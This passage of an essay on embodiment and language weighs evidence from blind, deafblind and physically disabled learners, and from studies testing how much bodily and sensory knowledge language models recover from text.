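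The experiment also gives a rough measure of how much the judge matters, because each group of judges read the same descriptions. Blind judges had about twice the d′ of ordinary sighted judges at telling who was really blind, and the sighted judges did better at telling who was really sighted. People are better at recognising impostors who claim to be like them. So Ribeiro and Lima were right to worry about judges, and the advantage doesn't depend entirely on thinking up clever questions, since the judges in this experiment didn't ask any questions.

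The mobility specialists had taught blind people to get around for an average of 13 years. If Collins is right, this long contact should have helped them to spot sighted pretenders. They did somewhat better than other sighted judges, but the difference was not statistically significant. There may be a real effect that 39 specialists were too few to confirm, or teaching people a skill may involve less listening to them than Collins has in mind.

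### What blind people know about colour and sight

Psychologists have studied the same question without asking anyone to pretend. Philosophers have often assumed that someone born blind could memorise facts about colour, such as that bananas are yellow, but could not understand colour as sighted people do. John Locke, for example, told of a studious blind man who decided that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

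Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared 20 people who were blind from birth with 19 sighted people (reported in Barratt 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But they understood how colour works in different kinds of thing as well as the sighted participants did. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour, but did not expect this of two cars. They also gave similar explanations and reasoned in similar ways about imaginary objects that nobody could have told them about.

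What people mention in conversation may explain this. Sighted people rarely tell each other that bananas are yellow, because they can all see it. They talk instead about why a sign is a certain colour, or what colour of car to buy. A blind listener can combine many such remarks into a general understanding of colour and still not know some of the simplest facts.

Blind people also know a lot about visual words. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, by Speed, Poort and colleagues, summarises earlier work in which Bedny's group found no difference between blind and sighted people's judgements of how similar verbs such as "sparkle" and "shine" are in meaning. Other studies found that blind people know orange is closer to yellow than to green. Questions about appearance are harder for them. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than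 bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be bigger than cows. When another team asked people to sort fruit and vegetables, the blind participants did not group them by colour, even though most could name the colours correctly.

In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, Musz, Silverman and Bedny compared what 18 people blind from birth and 18 sighted people understand about seeing. Participants listened to stories about someone looking at or hearing another person, then rated how likely the observer was to know things such as the other person's age or eye colour. Both groups thought that hair colour was easier to make out than eye colour, and that an observer would learn more from close up or from a longer look. But blind participants gave more weight than sighted participants to how long the look lasted, and less to distance. The blind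 participants' answers about vision also varied more from person to person. Musz and colleagues conclude that language is enough to learn what seeing depends on, but that experience "calibrates" how much each factor matters.

If that is right, a sighted judge who wants to catch a blind player pretending to see should ask about amounts. Anyone who has listened to sighted people knows that faces are harder to recognise from far away, but they may not know whether a sighted person could recognise a friend across a football pitch or read a number plate from ten metres. The tennis question was about an amount, and the blind player answered it well, so talk or touch must sometimes teach people about amounts too.

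In 2025 Speed and colleagues tested a wider range of words. They asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from early life and 17 sighted speakers to rate 100 nouns, including "butterfly", "cello" and "petrol". The ratings, from 0 to 5, were for how strongly people experience each thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The blind group's average rating for sight was 4.09 and the sighted group's was 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. The blind group rated touch higher, averaging 3.35 against the sighted group's 2.74.

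The researchers asked how "people" experience these things because they assumed that blind participants, if asked about their own experience, would give 0 for sight every time. The task is therefore rather like an imitation game in which a blind person has to report what the sighted majority would say. On average, blind participants did this well. But similar averages can hide disagreement about particular words, and the two groups' ratings agreed less closely for sight (a correlation of 0.55) than for any other sense. For smell the correlation was 0.94. Blind participants rated perfume as less visual than sighted participants did, perhaps because they had never seen the bottles, and rated satin and kerosene as more visual. The higher ratings for touch also suggest that blind people draw partly on what they learn by touch, rather than only copying how sighted people describe the world.

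### Does it help to be there?

Ribeiro has studied how people learn practical work in industry. He took his doctorate with Collins and Evans and later spent a year with Dreyfus at Berkeley. He distinguishes between learning through talk alone, learning through talk combined with seeing the work up close, and learning by doing the work. Among the people he studied, novices training for mining jobs found it helpful to visit their future workplace, and translators who needed to understand a technical trade felt that they understood more once they had been close to the work.

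Ribeiro and Lima conclude that the kind of immersion people have determines what they can understand. They add that there is "not a single example" of anyone gaining interactional expertise from talk alone.

Collins and Evans answer that being there is an efficient way to learn the language but may not be necessary. People who learn only by talking are rare because any sensible newcomer will look at the equipment if they can. The training programmes that Ribeiro studied never gave anyone years of talk without a view of the work, so they can't show what such talk would have achieved. This is correct, but if nobody has had that kind of training, Collins and Evans can't point to its success either.

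Collins had some direct experience of the field, since he visited every major gravitational wave detector, but he doubts that this taught him much physics. A visitor to LIGO sees miles of concrete covers, some steel tubes, and a control room with screens that even he mostly can't read. He thinks the visits helped mainly because they gave him time with the physicists and something to chat about, such as the sunset over Rattlesnake Mountain.

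Collins recalls one exception, at a Japanese detector called TAMA, which had unexplained noise. Many physicists suspected that stray light was bouncing off the inside of the tube that carried the laser beam. Collins's host told him that this couldn't be the cause, because knocking or shaking the tube didn't change the output. Later, at a conference in Kyoto, LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, repeated the stray-light theory to Collins. Collins told him about the shaking, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins can't remember whether he had knocked on the tube himself or only heard about it. He argues that it makes no difference, because Sanders certainly hadn't knocked on it and was convinced anyway.

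The story shows that a description can sometimes replace a visit. But Sanders could follow the description at once because he, like almost anyone who reads it, already knew what happens when you knock on a metal tube. The blind and colour-blind players had that sort of knowledge too, since each lacked only one kind of experience and could use all the others to make sense of what they heard.

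## How little body is enough to learn a language and a way of life

The blind and colour-blind players in the imitation games each lacked one kind of perception but otherwise had ordinary bodies. Madeleine J., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, had much more limited use of her body. She was born blind and with cerebral palsy, which affects muscle control, and her family had looked after her at home all her life. She was about sixty when she entered a hospital near New York in 1980. Both sides of the embodiment debate have since used her case as evidence of how much of a body a speaker needs.

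### Madeleine's hands

Sacks described her in "Hands", a chapter of *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). In the extracts on the website book excerptise, he finds her eloquent and exceptionally intelligent and assumes she reads Braille, but she can't. She has relied on other people and talking books for all her reading because she can do nothing with her hands, which she calls "useless godforsaken lumps of dough".

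This surprised Sacks, since cerebral palsy doesn't usually make the hands useless. He found that Madeleine's hands could feel normally, but she couldn't identify objects with them and didn't try to explore. He wondered whether she had never learned to use them because other people had always done everything for her, so he asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. According to *EP#20*, an online summary of the chapter, she got hungry and grabbed a bagel. Within a month she could recognise many kinds of objects, including faces, by touch, and she later became known for the faces she modelled in clay.

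Collins and Evans describe Madeleine as "almost totally disabled from birth". That roughly describes what she had done in her first sixty years, but her hands were capable of more. Collins says this makes no difference, because his argument would be the same if she had been perfectly fit but had never used her eyes and limbs. He is right that she was fluent before she reached for the bagel, so she can't have needed to use her hands to become fluent. But she had always been able to feel with them, so her case can't show that she would have learned to speak without any feeling in her body.

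### Lenat's argument and the replies

Douglas Lenat, of the Cyc project, and Dreyfus both appeared in the television series *The Machine That Changed the World*, which cut between separate interviews to create a debate. Dreyfus (1992) thought he himself "came across as dubious but ill-informed". Lenat answered his claim about bodies with the case of Madeleine, who could neither see nor use her hands but had acquired common sense from the books people read to her. If she didn't need a normal body, Lenat reasoned, neither did a computer. He thought the computer needed only descriptions of perception, emotion and movement that were detailed enough for it to reason about them.

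Dreyfus replied that Madeleine "is certainly not like a computer". She had physical and emotional feelings. Her body had an inside and an outside, and other people could move it around in the world. She was also good at dealing with people. All this helped her imagine herself in someone else's place. If a character in a novel was locked out in the snow, for example, Madeleine knew what it was to be cold and on the wrong side of a door.

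This reply works against Lenat, because you can't conclude from a person who lacked sight and the use of her hands that a machine can do without everything else. But Dreyfus says only that her bodily skills and imagination may have been necessary, and he describes much less of a body here than he asked for elsewhere. Someone whom other people push in a wheelchair doesn't have the practised body of a driver or a chess master. Dreyfus also quotes Sacks's remark that her imagination was filled with other people's images, "images conveyed by language", which Collins could use at least as well as Dreyfus can.

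Lenat's argument also leaves out how Madeleine learned to talk. She could follow a book only because she already knew the language, and she had presumably learned it from the people around her, as other children do. Collins agreed with Lenat that she hadn't needed a typical body, but still thought computers would fail because nobody could socialise them.

Selinger took Dreyfus's side and stressed that Madeleine's body gave her a sense of front and back. Collins thought it more interesting that she had become so fluent with only a "minimal body". These points are compatible. Her sense of front and back is a good reason not to compare her with a computer, and her fluency with so little body is a good reason to doubt that understanding a practice requires a body that can carry it out.

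Both sides were relying on a doubtful source. Collins and Evans call Sacks's account the first empirical basis for their strong hypothesis, but admit that it is "not a reliable source" because he had a different purpose. He was writing about Madeleine's hands. He didn't test her language, and no judge compared her answers with anyone else's. In December 2025 Rachel Aviv reported in the *New Yorker* that Sacks had admitted in his journals to inventing details in his case studies and to giving patients powers they lacked, including powers of speech. This doesn't prove that he exaggerated Madeleine's eloquence, but it is another reason not to rely heavily on his account.

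### Making the body smaller by degrees

In the 2007 exchange, Selinger and colleagues shifted the discussion from Madeleine to how anyone first acquires a language. Selinger valued Collins's evidence but thought Collins had misdescribed it and so underestimated how much people rely on their bodies. Collins complained that philosophers divide the world into agents with bodies and things without them. This puts Madeleine in the same class as an Olympic gymnast, and he thought it distracted from his proposal to study how socialisation declines as the body becomes more minimal.

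Selinger's side argued that people extrapolate from the bodily experience they have to experience they lack. Collins thought the useful question was how, and how much, they can do this in different circumstances. He later added that if any bodily experience were enough to understand any practice, there would be no specialists.

To carry out Collins's proposal, researchers would have to compare people with different amounts of bodily experience but similar amounts of conversation. Fluency might decline gradually as bodily experience decreases, or it might stay steady until some essential part is lost and then drop sharply. Collins's view suggests a sharp drop when the learner can no longer take part in conversation.

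This is hard to test because nobody can remove parts of a child's body as an experiment, and natural conditions that remove or disable them often change other things too. A child who can't move may also miss school, hear less conversation or have a brain injury. Nobody seems to have run the study as Collins described it, though individual cases cover some of the range.

### Interactional Imogen

By 2020 Collins had changed his mind about part of the Madeleine argument, and he credits the change to a thought experiment. He imagined a person living among heptapods, the seven-limbed aliens in the film *Arrival*, to learn their language. If the heptapods spoke only at a pitch that people can't hear, a device could convert the sound. But if their brains were too different from ours, no amount of time with them would be enough.

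Collins challenged Lenat's use of Madeleine by applying the same reasoning to cats and dogs. If her case proved that bodies don't matter, somebody could argue that a cat brought up in a human family should learn to talk. But Madeleine inherited a human brain, which neither a cat nor a computer has.

Collins now separated the "species body", the body typical of a species, from an individual's own body and from the generalised body of basic senses that people share with animals. He divided brains in a similar way. All people have the same "species brain", which can take on any number of "cultural brains" by absorbing different ways of life, but each person's "individual brain" limits how far they can go. He concluded that any sufficiently able person could come to understand any human culture through enough conversation, however unusual their body.

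Collins tests that conclusion with Imogen. He based her on Rachel Dolezal, a white woman who presented herself as black and led a local branch of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, until her deception came out in 2015. Imogen is honest about being white, but she identifies as black, spends years in the black community and becomes one of its political representatives. Collins argues that with enough immersion she could represent black culture as authentically as someone born black. He doesn't claim that Dolezal had learned enough to do this, that she was right to deceive people, or that having such a representative would be good politics.

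A critic of a draft suggested that real immersion would require being a victim of racism, and that without this Imogen would only have learned a set of statements. Collins replied that fluency lies between having an experience and knowing statements about it. He doubts that talk could let someone imagine giving birth or being tortured the way people who have been through it can, but he thinks that person might still answer a judge's questions equally well.

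Imogen has a complete working body, so her case is not evidence of how little body is enough. But the critic's objection points to the effect your body has on what other people say to you, which Collins plays down. Some people would speak more guardedly to Imogen because she is white. Collins acknowledges that access is unequal, citing the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois on black servants, who had to learn the world of their white employers, while the employers had no need to learn theirs. He treats this as a practical difficulty, not a limit on what a person could understand in principle. For anyone trying to join a group, though, having a body that its members accept may matter as much as being able to hear them.

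### Conditions that change the brain

Collins and Evans make an exception to their strong hypothesis for certain conditions present from birth, in a single sentence in a note to their 2015 paper. They don't say which conditions, but the reason is fairly easy to reconstruct. If a condition from birth has changed the brain a person learns with, comparing that person with a practitioner is no longer a fair test of what people can learn through talk.

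A baby born with dense cataracts needs surgery very early, because the brain has to receive images in infancy to develop normal sight. If surgeons operate years later, the eyes may work well but the person still won't see normally. In his 2020 paper, Collins allows for a similar problem with language. He includes people with a "wrongly developed brain", such as a feral child who didn't learn to speak by the necessary age, among those who can't acquire a new culture.

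The exception is reasonable, but Collins and Evans could use it to excuse almost any failure. Marina Bedny has found that in people blind from birth, parts of the brain that normally handle vision respond to spoken language. Their brains have developed very differently, yet they speak perfectly well. So before a test, Collins and Evans would need to say which conditions they expect to reduce fluency and why.

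The exception also partly supports Dreyfus. If being born without a sense changes the brain, then a person's own body can affect what they are able to learn, as can the typical body of the species. In 2020 Collins allowed that some of what we call brain processes may take place in nerves throughout the body. If so, a person with an unusual body would also have a somewhat unusual "brain", and body and brain would be harder to separate than his argument requires.

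### People who learned without sight, hearing or speech

Helen Keller, whom Turing cited, could see and hear for her first nineteen months. Laura Bridgman, who learned English in Boston fifty years before Keller, was two when scarlet fever destroyed her sight and hearing and most of her smell and taste. Her teacher, Samuel Gridley Howe, began by attaching labels with raised letters to objects such as keys and spoons. Bridgman later conversed by finger spelling and wrote letters and a journal.

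Marie Heurtin, born in France in 1885, is a better test because she was deaf and blind from birth. At ten she arrived at a convent school near Poitiers without any language. A nun took away a pocket knife that Heurtin was very fond of and gave it back when Heurtin made the sign for it. She later learned to sign, spell on her fingers and read Braille. Most accounts of her come from admirers, and independent tests of her language would be more convincing. The linguist Carol Chomsky ran such tests in the 1980s on three deafblind adults who followed speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Their English was close to normal, but they had lost their sight and hearing in childhood, not at birth.

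Deaf people who sign need neither the larynx nor the ears that Collins listed in *The New Orthodoxy*, though he allowed for equivalents. He also holds that people become fluent by practising speech, just as they learn any other skill. In 1962 the psychologist Eric Lenneberg described a boy who had never been able to articulate words but understood complicated spoken English and answered questions about a story by nodding or shaking his head. Richard Boydell, an Englishman with severe cerebral palsy, couldn't speak or use his hands. At about thirty he got a foot-operated typewriter and was soon writing long, grammatical letters. So a person can learn a great deal of a language by listening, with very little practice at producing it.

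Cases like Boydell's are convincing only if the person controls the device alone. In "facilitated communication", a helper steadies the arm of someone who can't speak while that person types. Controlled tests have repeatedly found that the helper composes the messages, usually without realising it.

### Limbs and the feeling of having them

Bencie Woll and Jechil Sieratzki studied young children with a form of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of the nerves that control muscles. The children couldn't crawl or walk unaided, but they were not behind in learning to talk, and some were ahead. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) found that five people born without arms, or with very short ones, recognised and predicted other people's hand movements as quickly and accurately as people with ordinary hands did. People can therefore understand what hands do without having hands, at least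 if they can watch other people's.

Another case suggests that an evolved brain may supply some of what the body lacks. In 2000 Peter Brugger and colleagues described a university-educated woman, A.Z., who was born without forearms or legs but had long felt vivid phantom limbs. When the researchers stimulated the part of her brain that normally controls the hand, she felt sensations in fingers she had never had. She may have inherited a rough plan of the human body, or built one by watching other people. Either way, we can't draw conclusions from her case about a machine that has no such brain.

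It also matters whether someone lost an ability late or never had it. The New York Review of Books recounts Sacks's case of Christina, who lost her sense of her body's position after a nerve infection and had to watch herself to control her posture. She could still describe her condition well, saying that her body was "blind and deaf to itself". But she had learned to talk while that sense was working, so her case shows that a person can keep a language without it, not that a person could learn one without it.

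Alexander Chesler and colleagues (2016) found two people who came much closer to never having had it. Because of a rare genetic fault, they had poor touch and very little sense of where their limbs were with their eyes closed. The researchers weren't studying language, but both patients could follow instructions and report what they felt. They could still see, hear and feel pain and temperature.

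### Which parts can be missing

The table sets out which parts of a body a person can lack from birth and still learn a language.

| Part of the body | Can it be missing from birth? | What the learners still had |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Yes, as deaf signers show | Sight, or touch if they were also blind |
| Sight and hearing together | Yes, if the accounts of Heurtin are right | Touch and movement |
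| Control of speech | Yes, for understanding and writing | Hearing and some way to respond |
| Arms and hands, or the ability to walk | Yes | Sight, hearing and some movement |
| Fine touch and a sense of limb position | Probably | Sight, hearing, pain and temperature |
| Any way to exchange messages | No known case | – |
| A location in the world | No known case | – |
| Needs and vulnerability | No known case | – |

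The people behind the "yes" answers each lacked something different and made up for it with something another of them lacked. Heurtin used her hands in place of eyes and ears, while Boydell listened. The table therefore doesn't show that one person could do without everything in its first five rows. Selinger and Mix raised this objection, and Collins (2004) replied to it in *The trouble with Madeleine*. The human cases can't settle it, because somebody who lacked all five would have almost no way of showing what they had learned.

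The ability to exchange messages may matter more than any other use of the body. The psychologist Rachel Mayberry has found that deaf people who are first exposed to a sign language late in childhood tend to have lasting difficulty with it. Many of them could see and move well and had loving families, but nobody had given them a language they could perceive. On Sacks's account, Madeleine did better than they did because she had far more conversation, even though she had far less use of her body. This comparison supports Collins, but it also makes Heurtin's late success surprising.

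Nobody has ever learned a language without some sense of where they were, though people can lack particular senses that provide it. People with Usher syndrome type 1, for example, are born deaf and without working organs of balance, but they can see which way is up and feel the ground beneath them, and many become fluent signers. Madeleine, who was blind and in a wheelchair, could hear whether a voice came from in front or behind. Selinger may be right that a first language depends on this sense of location, and no human case contradicts him.

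A person's needs are even harder to remove. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described children in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. One boy, who walked on burning coals in a street show, died before he was fourteen after jumping off a roof. Feeling no pain had made him more vulnerable, and he still needed food, sleep and other people as much as anyone else.

A baby's need for care also gives it company. Parents talk to babies while they feed, wash and comfort them, and Madeleine's dependence on her family kept her among people for sixty years. If needs help someone learn a language only by providing company, a learner without them could get its conversation some other way. An enactivist would say that needs contribute more, because words such as "hungry" and "afraid" mean something to us only because things can go badly for us. We can't tell from human cases which explanation is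 right, since everyone who has learned to talk has also needed looking after.

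## How much bodily experience can be learned from text

Heurtin, Boydell and Madeleine could all feel something, so their cases can't show what a learner with no body could learn. A language model trained only on text is much closer to such a learner. It has never smelled bread or been tired, and it has only what people with bodies have written about such things. Long before anyone could build such a machine, Robert French argued that the right questions would always reveal that it was a machine.

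### French's questions

French first made the argument in papers of 1988 and 1990, and restated it in 2000 in *Peeking behind the screen*. He recommended "subcognitive" questions, which people answer from associations they have built up over a lifetime and mostly can't explain. One asks people to rate "Flugly", from 1 to 10, as the name of a glamorous Hollywood actress. Most people would find it a dreadful name for her, though it might suit a teddy bear, perhaps because it sounds like "fluffy" and "cuddly". Another asks for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places. Anyone who crawled under a pile of leaves as a child knows how well they hide you.

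Before the test, French's judge puts a long list of these questions to a large random sample of people like the human player and records their answers. She then asks both players the whole list. She doesn't have to spot a strange answer, because she picks as the person whichever player's answers are statistically closer to the sample's.

French thought nobody could prepare a program for this. No rule determines what makes a good name for a teddy bear, and you won't find in a dictionary that children hide in leaves. Programmers couldn't store the answers either, because the judge can always invent another word. She might ask whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for air-filled bags that you tie to your feet to walk across a swamp.

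He was right that nobody could write all this down, and Dreyfus made much the same point about horse races. But he assumed a machine would have to get its associations from a programmer or from living as people do. A language model gets them from text. Plenty of people have written about children hiding in leaves, and a network can relate a made-up word to real words that share some of its letters.

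French (2012) accepted that with enough recordings, blogs and social media posts, a computer could answer questions about people's feelings that it would have had no hope of answering ten years earlier. But he still expected questions about the body to expose it as a machine. For example, if you press your palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time, the ring fingers won't part. In 2000 he had written that a machine without hands would need complete knowledge of the hand's muscles to predict this. But it could also read the answer, since French had published it. He replied that there were thousands of other such quirks. A judge could discover a new one at her desk during the test, and then a model would have to work out the answer from whatever it had read about hands.

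French admitted that many people would also fail his test, including those from other cultures or with disabilities, because it measures how closely a player matches the majority of one population. He also imagined a computer defending itself with the example of priests, who can advise couples because married people have talked to them about marriage all their lives. This argument is very close to Collins's own view.

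### How text preserves likeness

People often write about what things look, taste and feel like. But a program can also learn that two things are alike when nobody has compared them. Suppose it goes through a small collection of stories and recipes and counts how often three nouns occur near the words "sour", "squeeze" and "loud". The numbers here are invented:

| | sour | squeeze | loud |
|---|---|---|---|
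| lemon | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| lime | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| accordion | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The cosine is a common measure of how similar two rows are. You multiply the rows column by column, add up the results, and divide by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 10 for all three rows.

lemon and lime: (8 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 0 × 0) / (10 × 10) = 0.96

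lemon and accordion: (8 × 0 + 6 × 6 + 0 × 8) / (10 × 10) = 0.36

The program rates lemons as very similar to limes and slightly similar to accordions, because people write about squeezing all three. This pattern exists in the text because the writers had hands to squeeze with and tongues to taste with. A language model doesn't keep a table like this, but training gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts, because that helps the model predict text.

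Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, tested how much bodily information real text preserves. Mandarin speakers rated how strongly they experience each of 3,000 words through six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through movements of five body parts. For 2,859 of these words, the researchers then took the lists of numbers that represent them in a fairly simple program trained only on Chinese web pages and news. They fitted a formula to predict the ratings from these numbers and tested it only on words they had not used to fit it.

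The predicted ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.78 for sight but only 0.39 for taste. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 out of 5 for taste, while the formula predicted 3.0. The formula may predict taste poorly partly because most words have nothing to do with taste, so the ratings vary little, and partly because people find tastes hard to describe.

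No pictures were used, so the information must have come from text. But the formula needed people's ratings of thousands of words before it could predict the rest. The result shows that text contains the information, but not that a machine would use it without help.

### Colours, notes and flavours

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, compare the problem to landing on a planet whose inhabitants left only a huge archive of text, and trying to work out what their senses were like. They asked OpenAI's models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds or flavours were, and compared the ratings with people's judgements. The models received each item as text, with a colour given as the six-character code that web designers use.

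The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for both loudness and colour. They were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the timbre of musical instruments (0.42). The consonant result is better than it looks, because the agreement between two groups of people was only 0.46.

People hear notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings also jumped at exactly that distance. The pitch and consonant judgements were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them from earlier publications. The colour result is less impressive, because the codes give the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, and a model could do fairly well by comparing those amounts.

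The researchers also asked people and models to choose names for 330 colours. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, and GPT-4 used both when asked in Russian. But it chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, whereas people chose it for 15. GPT-4 had presumably learned that turquoise lies between blue and green, but not how small a part of that range people use the word for. Similarly, the blind participants in the study by Musz and colleagues knew what seeing depends on but weighed the factors differently from sighted people.

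### From feelings to movements

Taste was harder for the models than pitch, and movement was harder still. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 English words on 18 features. Seven of these aren't tied to any one sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is. Six are about the senses, and five are about moving particular parts of the body. For example, the ratings for "flower" include how much people experience it by smelling and how much through actions of the torso.

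With the original instructions, the models kept replying that they had no body and couldn't experience words by sensing or moving, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

The table shows the number of features on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Features not tied to a sense or movement (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
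|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are out of date, since the researchers collected most of them in 2023 and the companies have since replaced all four models. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the decline from left to right. People may not write much about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

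A later experiment shows why a low score is hard to interpret. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. On a separate set of words, they used the model's ratings and people's ratings to calculate how similar the words were to one another. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses even improved on English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

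Training on ratings gave the model no new senses, so it probably already contained much of the relevant information but had not been using it to answer rating questions. But the model may also have learned how people use a rating scale. It improved very little when the researchers trained it on questions and answers instead of ratings.

### What newer models leave out

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the best available in early 2026. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, taste, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The researchers estimate that the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.87. Larger models did better, so the gap on ratings has become fairly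 small.

The models matched people much less closely when they had to come up with associations themselves. For each of 293 abstract nouns, a model listed four properties or situations that came to mind. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared how often each category came up for each word in the models' answers and in people's. The best correlation between a model and people was only 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

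The models mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did overall, though often for different words. They mentioned feelings and other internal states much less often. These made up 32.5 percent of people's answers but 13.5 percent of GPT-5.4's and 7.6 percent of Gemini's. Nearly half of the answers from the three leading models were purely verbal associations, compared with about a quarter of people's.

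This is close to what French had in mind, because his judge compares a long list of answers with a human profile. Out of 100 associations, people would on average give about 32 about feelings and internal states, and GPT-5.4 would give about 13 or 14. A judge with these figures might well identify the model, although ordinary judges in conversation don't have them.

But the models may differ from people partly because of how they are trained, rather than because they lack bodies. Developers train them to be helpful assistants, and an assistant asked about "justice" may give something more like a definition. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small models with versions that had not had this extra training. Those versions were somewhat closer to people, with correlations of 0.45 instead of 0.36 for one model and 0.41 instead of 0.37 for the other. Changing the prompt helped too. When Claude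 was asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, its correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Most of the gap remained after either change, so the habits of an assistant probably explain only part of it.

### Adding pictures

If models are limited by learning only from words, training them on images too should help, at least with sight. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training included images, with the text-only models GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with sight. That association accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26 percent for Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because you can often see whether something is rough or smooth.

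But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and other results give reason to doubt that pictures explain its improvement. In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch and taste as on colour. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text alone, did about as well as GPT-4. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only models from the Qwen family with versions that can also process images, and both text-only models gave more humanlike ratings. In the larger pair, the correlation with human ratings was 0.70 for the text-only model and 0.52 for the version that can process images. The models in each pair may also differ in other ways, but nobody has yet clearly shown that pictures make a model's ratings more humanlike.

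Rating tests cover only words, however, and a model that has never processed a picture can't identify a lemon in one. To test grounding in Harnad's sense, researchers have to show the model things as well as words.

### A camera on a child's head

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 60 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. It learned to match some common words with pictures. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 2,441 hours from 48 children. Its model receives a frame of video and the words spoken at that moment, and learns to give similar numbers to words and images that occur together. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the model links the two.

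The researchers tested the model on 60 common objects by asking which of four photographs matched a word, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The best version got 81.6 percent right, but its image-processing part had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet, which no child has seen. When that part had learned only from the children's video, the model still did better than chance but far worse than 81.6 percent. Part of the difficulty is that, by the researchers' estimate, only about 16 percent of the frames came with speech that referred to something visible.

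They also trained a simple program on the words alone. Its similarity scores for nouns had a correlation of 0.45 with adults' judgements, compared with 0.31 for the model that learned from pictures. So even in the sort of thing parents say to small children, the words around a noun were a better guide to its meaning than what the camera recorded, though the pictures still contributed something that the transcripts didn't.

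Critics have objected that these models train on the same recordings many times in random order, whereas a child experiences each moment once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that learned to connect words with objects from a single pass through the video, in the order the child experienced it, with a modest store of earlier moments to revisit.

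A more serious limitation is that the child chose where to look and what to pick up, while the model only received the resulting video. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked about, and its movements pulled the other around in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements normally by sight. This supports Dreyfus's view of physical skill, but it doesn't show that a learner has to move to learn what words mean.

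### Robots and improvised hammers

French's questions about how well one thing would serve as another are partly about what a body can do with that thing. In 2000 Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson found that people think it sensible to dry wet feet with a shirt but not with a pair of glasses. A program of the time that learned from word patterns couldn't distinguish the two. When Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022, GPT-3 could distinguish them, but it accounted for only about a third of the effect this difference had on people's judgements. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the result may not hold for current models.

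In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and pictures from the web and trained it further on records of a robot's movements. When asked for an improvised hammer, the resulting system, RT-2, picked out a rock. Its builders credit the web training for abilities like this, because the robot data didn't cover them. In this case the robot's knowledge came from text, the reverse of what Dreyfus would have expected.

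Nobody seems to have tested whether training on a robot's movements makes a model's ratings or associations more like a person's. The models in the study by Xu and colleagues did worst on movement, so such training should help most there if the lack of a body is the problem.

### Matching answers and experience

Correlations can make a model look more human than it is. If a model rated every word one point too high, its correlation with people would still be perfect, but French's judge would notice. Many of the human ratings were also online before developers trained the models, so some of the agreement may come from memorization. Chen and colleagues used their simpler program partly to avoid this problem.

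Xu and colleagues' change to their instructions also affects what the ratings mean. A model that rates how strongly people experience "flower" through smell is reporting on human experience, much as a blind person reports on sighted people's experience when asked how visual a butterfly is. Harnad would say that the model's words still aren't connected to anything. Chalmers would expect the model to have at most a partial grasp of words like "red".

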